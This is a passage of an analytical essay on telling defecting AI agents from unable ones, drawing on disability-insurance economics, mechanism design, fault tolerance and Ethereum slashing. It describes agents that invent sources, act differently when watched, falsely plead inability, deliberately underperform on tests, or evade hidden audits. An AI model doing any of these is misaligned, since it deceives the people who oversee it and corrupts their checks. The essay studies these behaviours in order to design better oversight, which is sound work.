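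Small samples make this test unreliable. An agent that violates a norm in 10% of its entries has a 12% chance of producing 20 clean ones in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so a clean run under observation may be luck. It takes 29 clean entries to bring that chance below 5%.

The comparison also works only if the agent can tell when it is being monitored. A defector that never notices the monitoring, or that always assumes someone is watching, will behave the same in both conditions. Monitoring can also make an unable agent look unwilling. If the reviewer sends back faulty entries with comments, B may learn which references to leave out, and its improvement will look like a response to being watched. The reviewer should therefore watch without giving feedback until the test is over.

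### Whether the agent complies once it has the means

The most direct test of inability is to supply what seems to be missing. If 40% of agent B's entries contain invented references and that share falls to nearly zero once B has a search tool, the missing tool was very probably the cause. If nothing changes, B may lack something else, such as the skill to use the tool, or it may have been both unable and unwilling.

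Chen and colleagues' benchmark makes such tests possible by letting an investigator restart a failed task partway through with different inputs. They used these restarts to check which step had caused a failure, and their accuracy in identifying the step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. An investigator could likewise rerun the step where B collected references, this time giving B a search tool.

An easier task is a less informative test than a new tool because it also changes the agent's incentive. A invents sources partly because looking them up is slow. If A gets an entry that needs only one reference, it may well look that reference up, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that longer entries are beyond its ability. Giving an agent a new tool is a more convincing test if the tool takes some effort to use. If B uses a slow search tool when inventing references would be quicker, it has shown that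 it is willing as well as able. Even so, a defector that has falsely claimed to lack a tool may comply for a while after receiving one.

### Checking the agent's own account

An agent can also say why it broke the norm, and logs can easily verify some explanations. If B says that it has no search tool, its configuration file will show whether that is true. If another agent says that its tool was down, the tool's error messages should confirm it.

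Other claims take more work to check, and a lack of skill produces no error message. When an agent in Who&When failed to find something on the web, the annotators had to go through its browser history and visit the sites themselves to tell whether the information was unavailable or the agent had failed to retrieve it.

An agent may say something true that doesn't explain why it broke the norm. A's search tool might have been down when A invented a source, even though A would have invented the source anyway. An agent can also give a false account without lying. If B mistakes its invented references for real ones, it will report that it followed the norm.

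### Combining the evidence

Suppose 20% of the agents that break a norm are defectors and the other 80% are unable to comply. A reviewer finds that one agent's violations stop under observation, a pattern that appears in 60% of defectors and 10% of unable agents. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this agent is a defector:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

Out of 100 violators, 12 defectors and 8 unable agents would show the pattern, so an agent that shows it has a 0.6 probability of being a defector. With the illustrative payoffs used earlier, excluding an agent is better than helping it once that probability passes 0.5. At 0.6, excluding loses 8 points on average and helping loses 14. The system should therefore exclude all 20 agents, even though 8 of them were unable to comply, unless it can quarantine them for a loss of only 5 points each. Among the 80 agents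 that don't show the pattern, only 8 are defectors, so the system should help all 80.

The evidence improves the outcome, but by much less than perfect knowledge of every agent's motive would. Helping all 100 agents would earn an average of 2 points each. Excluding the 20 and helping the rest would earn 3.2, and quarantining the 20 instead would earn 3.8. Perfect knowledge would earn 8.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the initial estimate of how many violators are defectors. If only 10% are, the same evidence gives a 0.4 probability that the agent is a defector, and helping becomes better than excluding. The 60% and 10% likelihoods of the evidence are also hard to estimate, because doing so requires a set of agents whose motives are already known. A designer could create one by training some agents to defect and taking tools away from others, though real defectors might behave differently.

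A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, but only if it were independent of the first. Violations that occur when the agent stands to gain and violations that stop when it is observed may not be independent evidence, since carelessness at low stakes could explain both.

### A procedure for sorting violations

Slavkovik and colleagues propose a procedure that sorts violations into types without estimating probabilities. It has five steps:

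1. **Record the event.** Every observed event becomes a case. The file contains the agent's identity, the act, the time, the context, evidence such as logs, an account of what happened and any argument the agent offers.
2. **Detect the breach.** The system works out which norms applied in that context and whether the act broke any of them. If it broke none, the case ends there. If information is missing or inconsistent, the system tries to fill the gaps and then checks again.
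3. **Validate the argument.** A justification gives reasons for waiving the sanction, an excuse says that compliance was outside the agent's control, and an explanation says why the norm should change. At a minimum, an argument must be relevant, fit the recorded account and not conflict with reliable evidence.
4. **Assign one type.** Each breach gets exactly one of the five types in the table below.
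5. **Dispatch the case.** The type determines the response.

| Type | What qualifies | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exception | A validated justification that the enforcement policy accepts | Waive or reduce the sanction |
| Unintentional | A validated excuse | Usually a milder response, plus clearer information or education |
| Civil disobedience | Open protest, a validated explanation and readiness to accept the sanction | Sanction the agent and record the protest for a review of the norm |
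| Troll | An open violation with no argument, by an agent that boasts or provokes and wants the sanction | Sanction the agent and keep the case out of the review |
| Direct disobedience | Any other breach | Sanction the agent and audit the monitoring |

A driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency is an exception, while a car that always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines is a troll. In the knowledge base, A's invented sources would count as direct disobedience. B's would count as unintentional if B gave its missing search tool as an excuse and the system confirmed that the tool was missing.

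Slavkovik and colleagues also describe five kinds of excuse that Boella and colleagues distinguish:

- **Epistemic:** the agent did not know something relevant.
- **Power-based:** it lacked the ability to comply.
- **Norm-based:** it gave priority to a conflicting norm.
- **Counts-as:** it interpreted the norm as not covering the case.
- **Social:** everyone else does it.

B's excuse is power-based. The procedure doesn't distinguish the five kinds of excuse, so any validated excuse leads to the "unintentional" type. This loses information needed to choose a response. Education may help an agent that didn't know about the norm, but B knows the norm and needs a search tool. The excuse "everyone else does it" may be true even when the agent could have complied.

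If the system cannot validate an excuse, it treats the case as direct disobedience, so the burden of proof falls on the agent. B can point to its configuration file, but agent C, which has a search tool and sometimes misreads the results, would find it harder to prove that its errors are honest. An agent that doesn't realise it broke a norm will not offer an excuse.

If only half of the 80 unable agents in the earlier example can prove their excuse, the other 40 receive the same sanction as the 20 defectors. Two-thirds of the sanctioned agents are then unable ones, even if every false excuse is rejected. Most of the harm from these errors falls on the unable agents and their operators, and users lose whatever work the agents would have done. Accepting unproven excuses would shift the harm to the defectors' victims.

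Nobody knows how often the procedure would assign the right type, because Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested it. They argue that a toy version in a narrow domain would have revealed no more about the procedure's weaknesses than conceptual analysis does. They also assume that the institution running it makes no mistakes. The system can change a case's type if new evidence arrives, but they leave appeals to future work, so an agent given the wrong type has no set way to contest it.

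## What stops a defector from pretending to be unable?

If a system goes easier on agents that cannot comply, agent A has a reason to say that its search tool was broken. Suppose A gains g from inventing its sources, and reviewers always discover the violation. A then pleads inability. With probability v the reviewers believe it, and A bears only the restrictions that the system places on unable agents, such as extra review, at a cost of q. Otherwise A pays the full sanction s. Breaking the norm and then pleading inability does not pay if

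g < vq + (1 − v)s

Let g be 10 points, s 40 and q 2, and suppose that reviewers believe nine false pleas in ten. The right-hand side is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8, so A gains 4.2 points by pretending. A sanction of 40 points would easily deter A if the system accepted no pleas, but A expects to receive it only one time in ten. If reviewers fail to detect some violations, A's expected loss is even smaller.

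The condition determines whether A breaks the norm, but it does not make A honest afterwards. Once reviewers have found the invented source, A loses 5.8 points on average by pleading inability and 40 by confessing, so any defector that gets caught will plead. Reviewers therefore learn very little from the plea alone. They could add a penalty for pleas they find to be false, but with v at 0.9 it would have to exceed 342 points before A preferred to confess, and an honest agent that failed to prove its case would also incur it.

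### Harsher restrictions or better checks

One remedy is to raise q. If the restrictions take away 8 points instead of 2, an agent that makes a false plea loses 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 40 = 11.2 points on average, so it no longer gains by pretending. But the heavier restrictions also apply to B, whose plea is true.

Better checks avoid this. If reviewers believe only 70% of false pleas, A's expected loss is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 13.4 points, while q stays at 2. The checks must be more accurate, though, because reviewers who simply become more suspicious will also reject more true pleas. The table assumes that reviewers believe 95% of true pleas, except in the last row, where they believe 80%.

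| | Average cost of a false plea | Average cost of a true plea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original system | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Harsher restrictions (q = 8) | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| More accurate checks (v = 0.7) | 13.4 | 3.9 |
| More suspicious reviewers (v = 0.7) | 13.4 | 9.6 |

Suspicious reviewers burden honest agents exactly as much as the harsher restrictions do. Raising the sanction would also work, but it would have to more than double, to over 82 points, and some unable agents would receive it.

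Checks on people wrongly accept some claims of inability and wrongly reject others. *How Large are the Classification Errors* (Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust, 2004) estimated that, among people who applied for US disability benefits between 1992 and 1996, about 20% of those who received benefits were not disabled and 60% of those turned down were. Turning down more applicants would probably have hurt many disabled people. A statistical rule based on objective health indicators made significantly fewer errors than the actual process, so accuracy could have been improved without simply being stricter.

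A system can also choose restrictions that burden a pretender more than an honest agent. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, give an example with two workers, one of whom can earn twice the other's wage. The state wants to support the low earner without tempting the high earner to work less and claim the support. With no cap on the low earner's income, it can transfer at most 1.25 units. If it caps that income at 3.6 units, below what the low earner would choose, it can transfer 1.575. The cap is only a small nuisance to the low earner but would be a large one to a high earner claiming the support, so the state can make a bigger transfer that leaves the low earner better off overall.

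The knowledge base could do something similar by banning agents that say they lack a search tool from adding references, and having another agent add them. B would lose little, since its references were unreliable anyway, but A would lose the promotions it was inventing sources to win. If A loses 8 points from the ban and B only 2, A loses 11.2 points on average by falsely claiming to lack the tool, and B is no worse off than before. The form of the help matters for the same reason, because a search tool is valuable to B and nearly worthless to A, whereas both would benefit from a waiver of the norm.

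Nichols and Zeckhauser also consider "ordeals", burdens meant only to deter people who would gain little from a benefit. Ordeals are harder to get right. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, a field experiment on a cash-transfer programme in Indonesia, found that slightly harsher ordeals could burden applicants without necessarily improving the selection. Waiting times would have had to triple, to nine hours or more, to change the selection detectably. Tedious paperwork is even less promising as an ordeal for software, since A and B could fill in the same form with about the same effort.

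### How generous leniency can be

Disability insurance raises the same problem. People who cannot work need an income, but a generous benefit tempts people who can work to stop. In 1978 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees worked out the best insurance for a government that can see whether people work but not whether they are able to. Under this insurance, people who are able to work are indifferent between working and not working, and they work, according to the summary in *Disability Benefits as Social Insurance* (Waidman, Bound and Nichols, 2003). The benefit is as generous as it can be without leading them to quit.

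Such insurance reduces the reward for working. Diamond and Mirrlees (1985), in *Insurance Aspects of Pensions*, call this an implicit tax. Until the planned retirement age, working longer under their optimal plan raises a person's lifetime consumption, but by less than it raises their output.

In the knowledge base example, v = 1 when nobody can observe ability. Deterrence then requires g < q, so the restrictions on unable agents must take away more than the 10 points that a defector gains. That is hard on B, but the required loss falls as checks improve. When reviewers believe 90% of false pleas, q can be as low as about 6.7 points. When they believe fewer than 75%, q can be zero, because the risk of the full sanction is enough to deter A.

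Waidman and colleagues reach a similar view of US disability insurance. They show that a government should treat disabled and other non-working people the same if screening errors are too large. Their preliminary conclusion was that American screening was accurate enough to justify some difference in benefits, though perhaps not one as large as the programme offered.

The result applies to software, but less exactly. Agents gain different amounts from breaking a norm, so a level of q that just deters one will be too low for another and needlessly high for a third. The theory also usually treats ability as all or nothing, an assumption that Lindbeck and Persson, in *A continuous model of income insurance*, consider unrealistic for human health. It is also unrealistic for agent C, which could halve its 10% error rate by double-checking, so a plea of inability from C would be about half true.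 A system could excuse the 5% error rate that would remain after double-checking and sanction errors above it, but it would need to know both rates.

### Tags that an operator can fake

A system could also reserve leniency for agents with a visible sign of inability. George Akerlof called this "tagging" in a 1978 paper, reprinted as *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax* (2009). A government that guarantees everyone the same generous minimum income needs high tax rates to pay for it. If it uses characteristics such as age or employment status to identify groups that are needy on average, it can pay them well while keeping marginal tax rates relatively low.

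In the knowledge base, the tag might be a configuration file that lists no search tool. Agents with the tag would be treated leniently, and other agents would face the full sanction. But Waidman and colleagues point out that Akerlof's result holds only if tagging costs nothing and people cannot influence the characteristic. Nobody can turn 70 early to collect a benefit, but an operator can delete a search tool in seconds. A tag is more reliable when it depends on something the operator doesn't control, such as a publisher that blocks all automated readers.

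Where operators can produce the tag themselves, signs of preparation may give them away. In *Designing Optimal Disability Insurance*, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2006) argue that disability benefits should go only to people whose assets are below a limit. Someone who plans a false claim will want to save more beforehand, so the limit either disqualifies them or makes the plan unattractive. The closest equivalent for software is probably the configuration history. An operator that removed B's search tool the day before a large batch of entries should have to explain why.

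### Checking only some pleas

Reviewers can limit thorough checks of ability to agents that say they cannot follow a norm. The same reasoning appears in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), which considers a firm whose investors can learn how well it did only through a costly audit. If audits follow fixed rules, the best contract resembles an ordinary bond, in which the firm pays a fixed amount and investors audit it only if it says it cannot pay. A firm that pays in full needs no audit, because no firm gains by pretending to have done well.

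Townsend then shows that random audits can do better than guaranteed ones. When an audit is guaranteed, a firm that lies about its income loses so much that a somewhat smaller chance of an audit would still keep it honest, and every audit avoided saves money.

With the original figures, a defector no longer gains by pretending once v falls below about 0.79. If a check always exposes a false plea and reviewers believe every plea they don't check, they need to check about 22% of pleas. Each check uses 5 points, so this averages 1.1 points per plea, compared with 5 if they checked every plea. If a check exposes only 60% of false pleas, reviewers need to check just over 35% of pleas.

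Heavier sanctions would allow even fewer audits, and in some versions of Townsend's model audits can become almost arbitrarily rare. That result depends on his assumption that audits are never wrong. If audits were sometimes wrong, a system that relied on rare audits and enormous sanctions would occasionally ruin an honest agent.

### Testing software for a missing ability

Software is much easier to test than people are. Waidman and colleagues describe disability decisions that took a few months, or a year or more if the applicant appealed to a judge. Their best evidence on the accuracy of those decisions was a study published in 1969, which nobody had repeated. In that study, teams of doctors, psychologists and vocational counsellors examined applicants, sometimes at home. The teams judged some applicants fit for specific jobs other than their old ones, and 36% of those applicants had been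 awarded benefits. A reviewer who doubts A's claim that it is unable to comply can give a copy of A a working search tool and fifty entries to write, and can repeat the test a week later.

However, such a test gives firm evidence of ability only when an agent passes, and no firm evidence of inability when it fails. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) mentions a type of scheduling problem in which agents can claim to be slower than they are but not faster. A fast worker can always slow down. Similarly, an agent that fails to find a real source may be holding back. Researchers have shown that language models sometimes underperform on purpose in tests.

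Repeating a test helps only if the agent cannot recognise it. Suppose reviewers hide five tests among ordinary entries, and each has a 20% chance of catching an agent using a tool it claims is broken. If the tests are independent, the agent has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five. But if the agent has learned never to use a tool after claiming it is broken, the tests are not independent, and it may be as likely to pass all five as to pass one.

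To pretend consistently, however, A must also avoid using the tool in its ordinary work, so it loses whatever it would have gained from the tool. Hidden tests may deter A mainly through this loss, because they make any use of the tool unsafe.

### Declaring abilities in advance

An agent's claim that it can't do a task is easier to check if the agent said what it could do before it had anything to excuse. Suppose every agent that joins the knowledge base lists the tasks it can perform and receives only work on its list. If A lists source-finding, it can later claim only that something broke, and error logs should show whether that is true. If A leaves source-finding off the list so that it can claim inability later, it gets no entries that need references and cannot win promotion with them.

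Agents may also exaggerate their abilities in order to get work. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2013) describes a naive protocol in which each agent reports how likely it is to succeed. The agent reporting the highest chance gets the task, and earns a fixed amount if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If trying takes little effort, an unreliable agent loses little by exaggerating.

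*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) gives an example in which every agent receives 0.4 if the task succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails, no matter who performs it. This removes the temptation to pretend to be unable, because every agent wants the task to go to the one most likely to succeed, even if that is a rival. The chance of success in the example is at least 0.6, so no agent expects to lose by taking part. The scheme would be less effective on A, which also earns promotions from the entries it writes.

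A system can also test declarations. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026), each agent reports its own competence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance of an audit can depend on the report. A knowledge base could use this to focus its tests on the declarations that agents would gain most from faking.

*Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) describes a more complete design called Agent World, a protocol for agents that act on someone's behalf. Each agent publishes a signed manifest listing the types of task it can do, and any type not listed counts as outside its competence. The agent can also state in the manifest whether it will offer such tasks to other agents, refer them to its owner, or decline them. If it promises to offer them to others but has no right to post them, the protocol treats the promise as "decline". An agent that takes on work beyond its abilities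 risks forfeiting a deposit, called its stake.

B has no search tool, so it cannot find sources, but it can pass the references on to an agent that can. If B commits to doing that in its manifest and invents references anyway, the missing tool no longer excuses it.

B still has to notice that it cannot do the task. Qian calls the part of an agent that does this the detector, and the protocol cannot verify that the detector works. Qian also proves that some detectors cannot work. If B cannot distinguish the real references it remembers from the ones it invents, any filter that relies on B's own view of them will pass both at the same rate, so one that lets through 80% of the real references also lets through 80% of the invented ones. A separate program that looks up each reference does not have this limitation.

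There is little evidence that the design works. Agent World's manifest rule is a specification that passes a software test, and Qian has no data from agents using it. The claim that overconfident agents would lose their stakes and go broke is therefore a prediction. The stake also doesn't stop an agent from understating its abilities. The only deterrent is losing work, which will matter little to an agent with plenty of other work.

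### Agents that stay unable

B's claim that it cannot find sources may be true and still be a problem, because its operator may have decided that a search tool isn't worth buying. No test of B will reveal that decision, since B really lacks the ability.

Leaving a gap in an agent's abilities can be reasonable. Qian compares a specialist, which hands over the tasks it cannot do, with a generalist, which carries abilities it rarely uses. The specialist does better if its gains from specialising exceed the cost of recognising those tasks, paying someone else to do them and absorbing the losses from any it misses. But in the knowledge base, some of those costs fall on other people. If the knowledge base finds B's references for free and readers put up with the mistakes, B's operator can save money by leaving the gap in place.

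Suppose a search tool costs the operator k points, and that buying it ends both the restrictions on B, which cost q points per entry, and the free help, which is worth h. Leaving aside any other benefit of the tool, buying it pays over n entries only if

n(q − h) > k

With q = 2 and h = 3, an operator that paid for the tool would then be 1 point worse off on every entry, so it will never buy one. If q rises to 4 and the tool costs 20 points, the operator recovers that cost after 20 entries. But the higher q also applies to agents that nobody knows how to repair. Charging operators for the help, or putting a deadline on the leniency, has the same drawback.

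A reward for improvement avoids that. Parsons (1996), in *Imperfect 'tagging' in social insurance programs*, derived the best disability scheme for a government that tags some able people as disabled and fails to tag some disabled people. The scheme gives extra payments to people who carry the tag and work anyway. If the knowledge base gave B's operator a 3-point bonus for each entry with real references that B found itself, the operator would gain 2 points per entry by buying the tool, even with q still at 2. It would recover the 20 points after 10 entries. The bonus would have to be temporary, or able agents would seek the tag to collect it.

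Rules meant to catch pretenders can also discourage improvement. According to Waidman and colleagues, the US disability programme treats working during the application as evidence that the applicant is not eligible, which gives applicants a reason not to try working. B's operator has a similar reason not to try improving B if the first real reference B finds brings back the full sanction for every later mistake. Letting B keep its lenient treatment for a fixed number of entries after it first succeeds would make trying less risky, but it would also let some pretenders keep theirs for just as long.

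## Can penalties be set without knowing why an agent failed?

Agent A claims it could not comply only because the claim might reduce its sanction. If the sanction depended on the act alone, A would gain nothing by making the claim, and reviewers would have no such claims to check. Distributed computing, the study of systems in which many computers work on a shared task, has mostly taken this approach. Its engineers classify what a faulty computer does and design systems to tolerate that behaviour, whatever its cause.

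### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

Each computer in such a system is called a node. A node with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more. A node with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different answers to different nodes. The term "Byzantine fault" covers both malice and malfunction because the other nodes see only the faulty node's messages.

A system can use redundancy to tolerate either kind of fault, but Byzantine faults require more of it. Suppose several nodes hold copies of a record and up to f of them are faulty. If faulty nodes can only crash, f + 1 copies are enough, because at least one node will answer and its answer will be correct.

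Now suppose that the faults are Byzantine and there are n copies. The reader cannot wait for all n answers, since f of them may never arrive, so it has to decide after n − f. The missing answers might come from nodes that are merely slow, in which case f of the answers already received could be false. The true answers outnumber the false ones if

n − 2f > f, or n > 3f

Tolerating one Byzantine node takes four nodes in total, and tolerating two takes seven. A knowledge base could have four agents check each reference, as long as they don't all share the same fault. Copies of one model might.

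### Separating selfish nodes from the rest

This arithmetic works only if there is a limit on the number of faulty nodes. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, argue that no such limit is plausible when the nodes belong to different owners, because every owner might gain by cheating. Their BAR model has three classes of node:

- **Byzantine** nodes may deviate from the protocol in any way and for any reason.
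- **Altruistic** nodes follow the protocol even when deviating would pay.
- **Rational** nodes deviate if and only if it increases their net benefit, which the designers know how to calculate.

The designers set incentives that make following the protocol the best choice for rational nodes, so the system can tolerate any number of them. Redundancy lets a system of n nodes also tolerate up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine nodes, or seven in a system of 23.

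The model classifies nodes by whether the designers' incentives can be relied on to change their behaviour. Broken and malicious nodes are both Byzantine, so the model does not separate defection from inability. Agent A would be rational, because it invents sources to win promotion and would stop if that no longer worked. Agent B would be Byzantine, because no incentive will give it a search tool. But a saboteur who values the damage itself would also be Byzantine, and so would the copies of o3 that withheld information without gaining anything. Aiyer and colleagues also put rational nodes that collude in this class.

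### A backup service that punishes provable acts

Aiyer and colleagues used the model to build BAR-B, a service whose members store encrypted pieces of each other's files. They intended it for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory. The pieces are redundant enough to rebuild a file when some are missing. In a ten-node system that tolerates two Byzantine nodes, a member contributes 1.3 gigabytes of disk space to back up one gigabyte.

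A node that accepts a piece signs a receipt. When the owner asks for the piece back, the node must return it, show that its 30-day lease has expired, or show that the owner has since replaced it. If the node signs any other answer, the answer and the receipt together prove misbehaviour, and all the other nodes evict the node. A student who deleted the piece to save space and a student whose disk corrupted it would get the same treatment.

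Failing to answer a request is harder to punish, because the node that complains may be lying. BAR-B lets the owner send the request through a "witness", a role that the nodes perform jointly so that no single faulty node can corrupt it. If no answer arrives in time (a week, in the prototype), the nodes sign a statement that none came, which counts as proof.

Some misbehaviour leaves no proof. For example, a node may be allowed to report that a message never arrived, and nobody else can tell whether that is true. BAR-B removes the incentive to lie by making the report as long as the longest message it could replace, so a false report saves no bandwidth. Nodes can also impose extra work, called penance, on a node that they consider late.

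The service does allow for honest failure, since people use backups because disks fail. A node that loses its data can take a new identity, recover its files and get a grace period during which it doesn't have to return the pieces it lost. Nobody checks whether the disk really failed. But each member has only a few identities, for example three at the start and one more every two years, and each new identity inherits the old one's unfinished obligations. A member that makes a false claim therefore uses up an identity it may need later. However, a member with unreliable hardware can run out of identities without making a false claim.

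### What Ethereum charges for absence

BAR-B relies on a trusted authority to admit members and give each one a verifiable identity. Ethereum, a public blockchain, has no such authority. Instead, anyone who deposits a stake of at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, can run a validator, which proposes blocks of transactions and votes on other validators' blocks. Validators vote once per epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes, and a block becomes final when validators holding two-thirds of the total stake have voted for it.

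A validator that misses a vote loses about what it would have earned. According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, published by ethereum.org, a vote has three parts, with weights of 14, 26 and 14. A validator that votes correctly and on time earns all 54 units. One that misses the vote loses 40, because there is no penalty for missing the last part. If x is the share of epochs in which a validator votes, it breaks even when

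54x = 40(1 − x)

so when x is about 0.43. A validator that is offline for an afternoon has little to worry about. Beekhuizen (2020), in *Validated, staking on eth2*, concluded that operators need not go to extreme lengths with backup machines, which can do more harm than good.

Absence becomes expensive when it stops the whole system. If more than a third of the stake is offline, no block can become final. After four epochs without finality, Ethereum starts an "inactivity leak", which drains the stake of absent validators until those still voting hold two-thirds of what remains. Benjamin Edgington explains the calculation in eth2book.info's *Inactivity leak*. Each validator has a score that rises by 4 when it misses an epoch and falls by 1 when it votes correctly, but never goes below zero. In every epoch it loses

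score × stake / (4 × 16,777,216)

The score keeps rising while a validator is offline, so its total loss grows roughly with the square of the time it spends offline. In Edgington's simulation, a validator that starts with 32 ETH and stays offline loses about half of it and faces removal after almost three weeks. If 40% of the stake went offline, that stake would have to shrink by a quarter before the other 60% made up two-thirds of the total, which would take about two weeks.

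An earlier version of the leak had no individual scores. A validator that performed 90% of its duties lost a tenth as much as one that was absent throughout. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin called this arguably unfair. Under the present rule, the score of a validator that votes in a share p of epochs changes on average by 4(1 − p) − p, or 4 − 5p, per epoch. A validator that votes at least 80% of the time therefore loses almost nothing. The rule spares most operators who are trying to stay online, without needing information about their efforts, but one who can manage only 70% still loses stake.

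### Slashing and the correlation penalty

Ethereum has a separate penalty for validators that contradict themselves. Validators sign every block and every vote, so two signed blocks for the same position in the chain, or two conflicting votes, are proof of a violation. Once another validator includes this proof in a block, Ethereum "slashes" the offender, which means taking part of its stake and removing it from the network. The loss has three parts:

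1. The validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its stake, or 0.0078 ETH out of 32.
2. Its stake stays locked for about 36 days, and it loses as much as if it had missed every vote. With about a million validators, this comes to roughly 0.06 ETH.
3. On day 18 it pays a correlation penalty, which depends on how much other stake Ethereum has slashed at around the same time.

The first figure comes from Ethereum's *Electra* specification, in force since May 2025. Before then, the immediate loss was 1/32 of the stake, or 1 ETH, which some guides still give. Ethereum's *beacon chain* specification for the December 2025 upgrade lists no change to slashing. As of late November 2026, the next upgrade had no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

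Let B be the validator's stake, T the stake of all active validators, and S the total stake slashed within 18 days before or after the validator's own slashing. Then

correlation penalty = min(B, 3 × S × B / T)

Modali and Natale (2025), in *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*, counted 1,069,029 active validators. If each has 32 ETH, the total stake T is about 34.2 million ETH. In an isolated case, the slashed stake S is 32 ETH, so the penalty is 3 × 32 × 32 / 34.2 million, or about 0.00009 ETH. If Ethereum slashes a third of all stake, S is T/3, so the penalty is 3 × (T/3) × 32 / T = 32 ETH, the validator's entire stake.

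| Stake slashed in the same period | Correlation penalty on 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| One validator | 0.00009 ETH |
| 39 validators | 0.0035 ETH |
| 1% of all stake | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% of all stake | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

The penalty reaches its maximum at one third because that is the smallest share of stake that could make two conflicting blocks final. Each block needs votes from two thirds of the stake. Together that makes four thirds, so at least one third of the stake must have voted for both. If both blocks became final, an attacker could spend the same money once in each version of the ledger. A single validator that contradicts itself cannot make conflicting blocks final.

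Another reason, according to Beekhuizen, is that Ethereum's designers assume a few slashings are honest mistakes and a large number are an attack. So the rule does rely on a guess about motive, based on the number of violators. If a third of the stake ran the same program and a bug made it sign conflicting votes, the guess would be wrong, and every validator involved would lose its whole stake.

The main argument for treating the bug like an attack is that two conflicting final ledgers do the same damage whichever one caused them. Invented references also do more harm when many entries share the same one. If only one entry cites a clinical trial that never took place, a careful reader may notice that no other entry mentions it, but if thirty entries cite it, cross-checking them will only make the reader more confident that the trial happened.

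The penalty can also influence operators before anything goes wrong. It can't deter them from having a bug they don't know about, but it can encourage them to choose software that few others use. The Ethereum Foundation's *validated why client diversity matters* (2020) describes this incentive as intentional.

### Who gets slashed

Most slashings appear to be honest mistakes. Rated's *Slashings*, a public tracker, had recorded 573 slashed validators in 151 events by June 2026. Two professional operators, Kraken and Bitcoin Suisse, accounted for 207 of those validators. Edgington's *Slashing*, on eth2book.info, says that, as far as anyone can determine, every case but one came from an operator running the same validator key on two machines, perhaps in a misguided attempt to stay online. The exception was a deliberate attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. Consensys'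 *understanding slashing in ethereum staking* also attributes most slashings to operators accidentally using one key in two places.

In a typical case from September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators belonging to the staking company Ankr. According to SSV Network's *slashing post mortem september 2025* (2025), Ankr confirmed that a maintenance mistake had started a second copy of its validators. At current rates, each validator would have lost about 0.07 ETH over the whole process, or 0.2% of a 32 ETH stake.

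Some other cases are harder to call honest mistakes. In February 2021 the company Staked had 75 validators slashed and lost about 18 ETH. The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug* (2021) reports that Staked had turned off a database that protects against slashing because it wanted better performance and higher rewards. Staked had not intended to sign conflicting votes, but it had knowingly removed a safeguard for gain. Ethereum's slashing penalty applied without anyone having to decide whether this was defection.

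These accounts of the causes are informed judgements. Ethereum doesn't record why a validator contradicted itself, so there is no official count of mistakes and attacks. The scarcity of attacks could mean that slashing mostly punishes people who needed no deterring, or that it deters attackers so well that only accidents remain. Edgington took the first view of the immediate penalty. He thought it was unduly harsh on small operators and wanted to remove it. The 2025 upgrade made it 128 times smaller.

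It helps that any validator can avoid slashing by doing nothing. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) proves that a validator following the protocol never breaks the slashing rules by accident. An operator who suspects a second copy of a validator is running can switch both off and lose only the small penalty for missed votes.

A knowledge base could copy this by penalizing agents lightly for marking a claim "source needed" and more heavily for inventing a reference. Agent B could then comply without a search tool, provided it can tell which of its references are invented. If it can't, it will receive the heavier penalty for something it could not avoid.

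### When violators control the punishment

A penalty also has to reach the violator. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, point out that Ethereum's validators decide which transactions enter the ledger, including the transactions that slash them. They describe an attack with no risk to the attackers:

1. Validators register their willingness to attack with a program on the blockchain. They sign no conflicting votes, so there is nothing to slash.
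2. After a deadline, the program adds up the stake of everyone who registered. If there isn't enough for the attack, it calls the attack off and nobody loses anything.
3. If there is enough, the validators sign conflicting blocks and keep the evidence out of the ledger until they have withdrawn their stakes.

Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that joining an attacking coalition is a Nash equilibrium for self-interested validators, however small the gain and however large the stake. The proof assumes the coalition has more power than it needs to finalise conflicting blocks. It also leaves out the fall in the currency's value that an attack might cause, which could be a strong deterrent by itself.

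If Chung and Liu-Zhang are right, the maximum correlation penalty may be more reliable against accidents than against attacks, because a large enough coalition has a plan for suppressing the evidence and operators caught by a shared bug do not. They suggest that outside authority, such as a court or a vote to restore the ledger, may be the only effective remedy after such an attack. A system of AI agents can reduce this risk by having someone other than the agents apply the sanctions.

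### Which norms leave proof

Ethereum's slashing rules can work without considering motives because they meet a demanding standard of evidence. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines this standard, called accountable safety. If validators finalise conflicting blocks, a cryptographic proof must identify at least a set number of violators and must almost never identify an honest validator. "Honest" here means following the protocol, so an operator who runs two copies of a validator by mistake is not honest.

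Few of the norms that matter for AI agents come close to this standard. Some examples from the knowledge base are:

| Norm | Evidence of a violation | Can others verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never sign two conflicting versions of an entry | Both signed versions | Yes |
| Answer a reviewer within a week | A joint statement from several witnesses | Yes, if enough witnesses are reliable |
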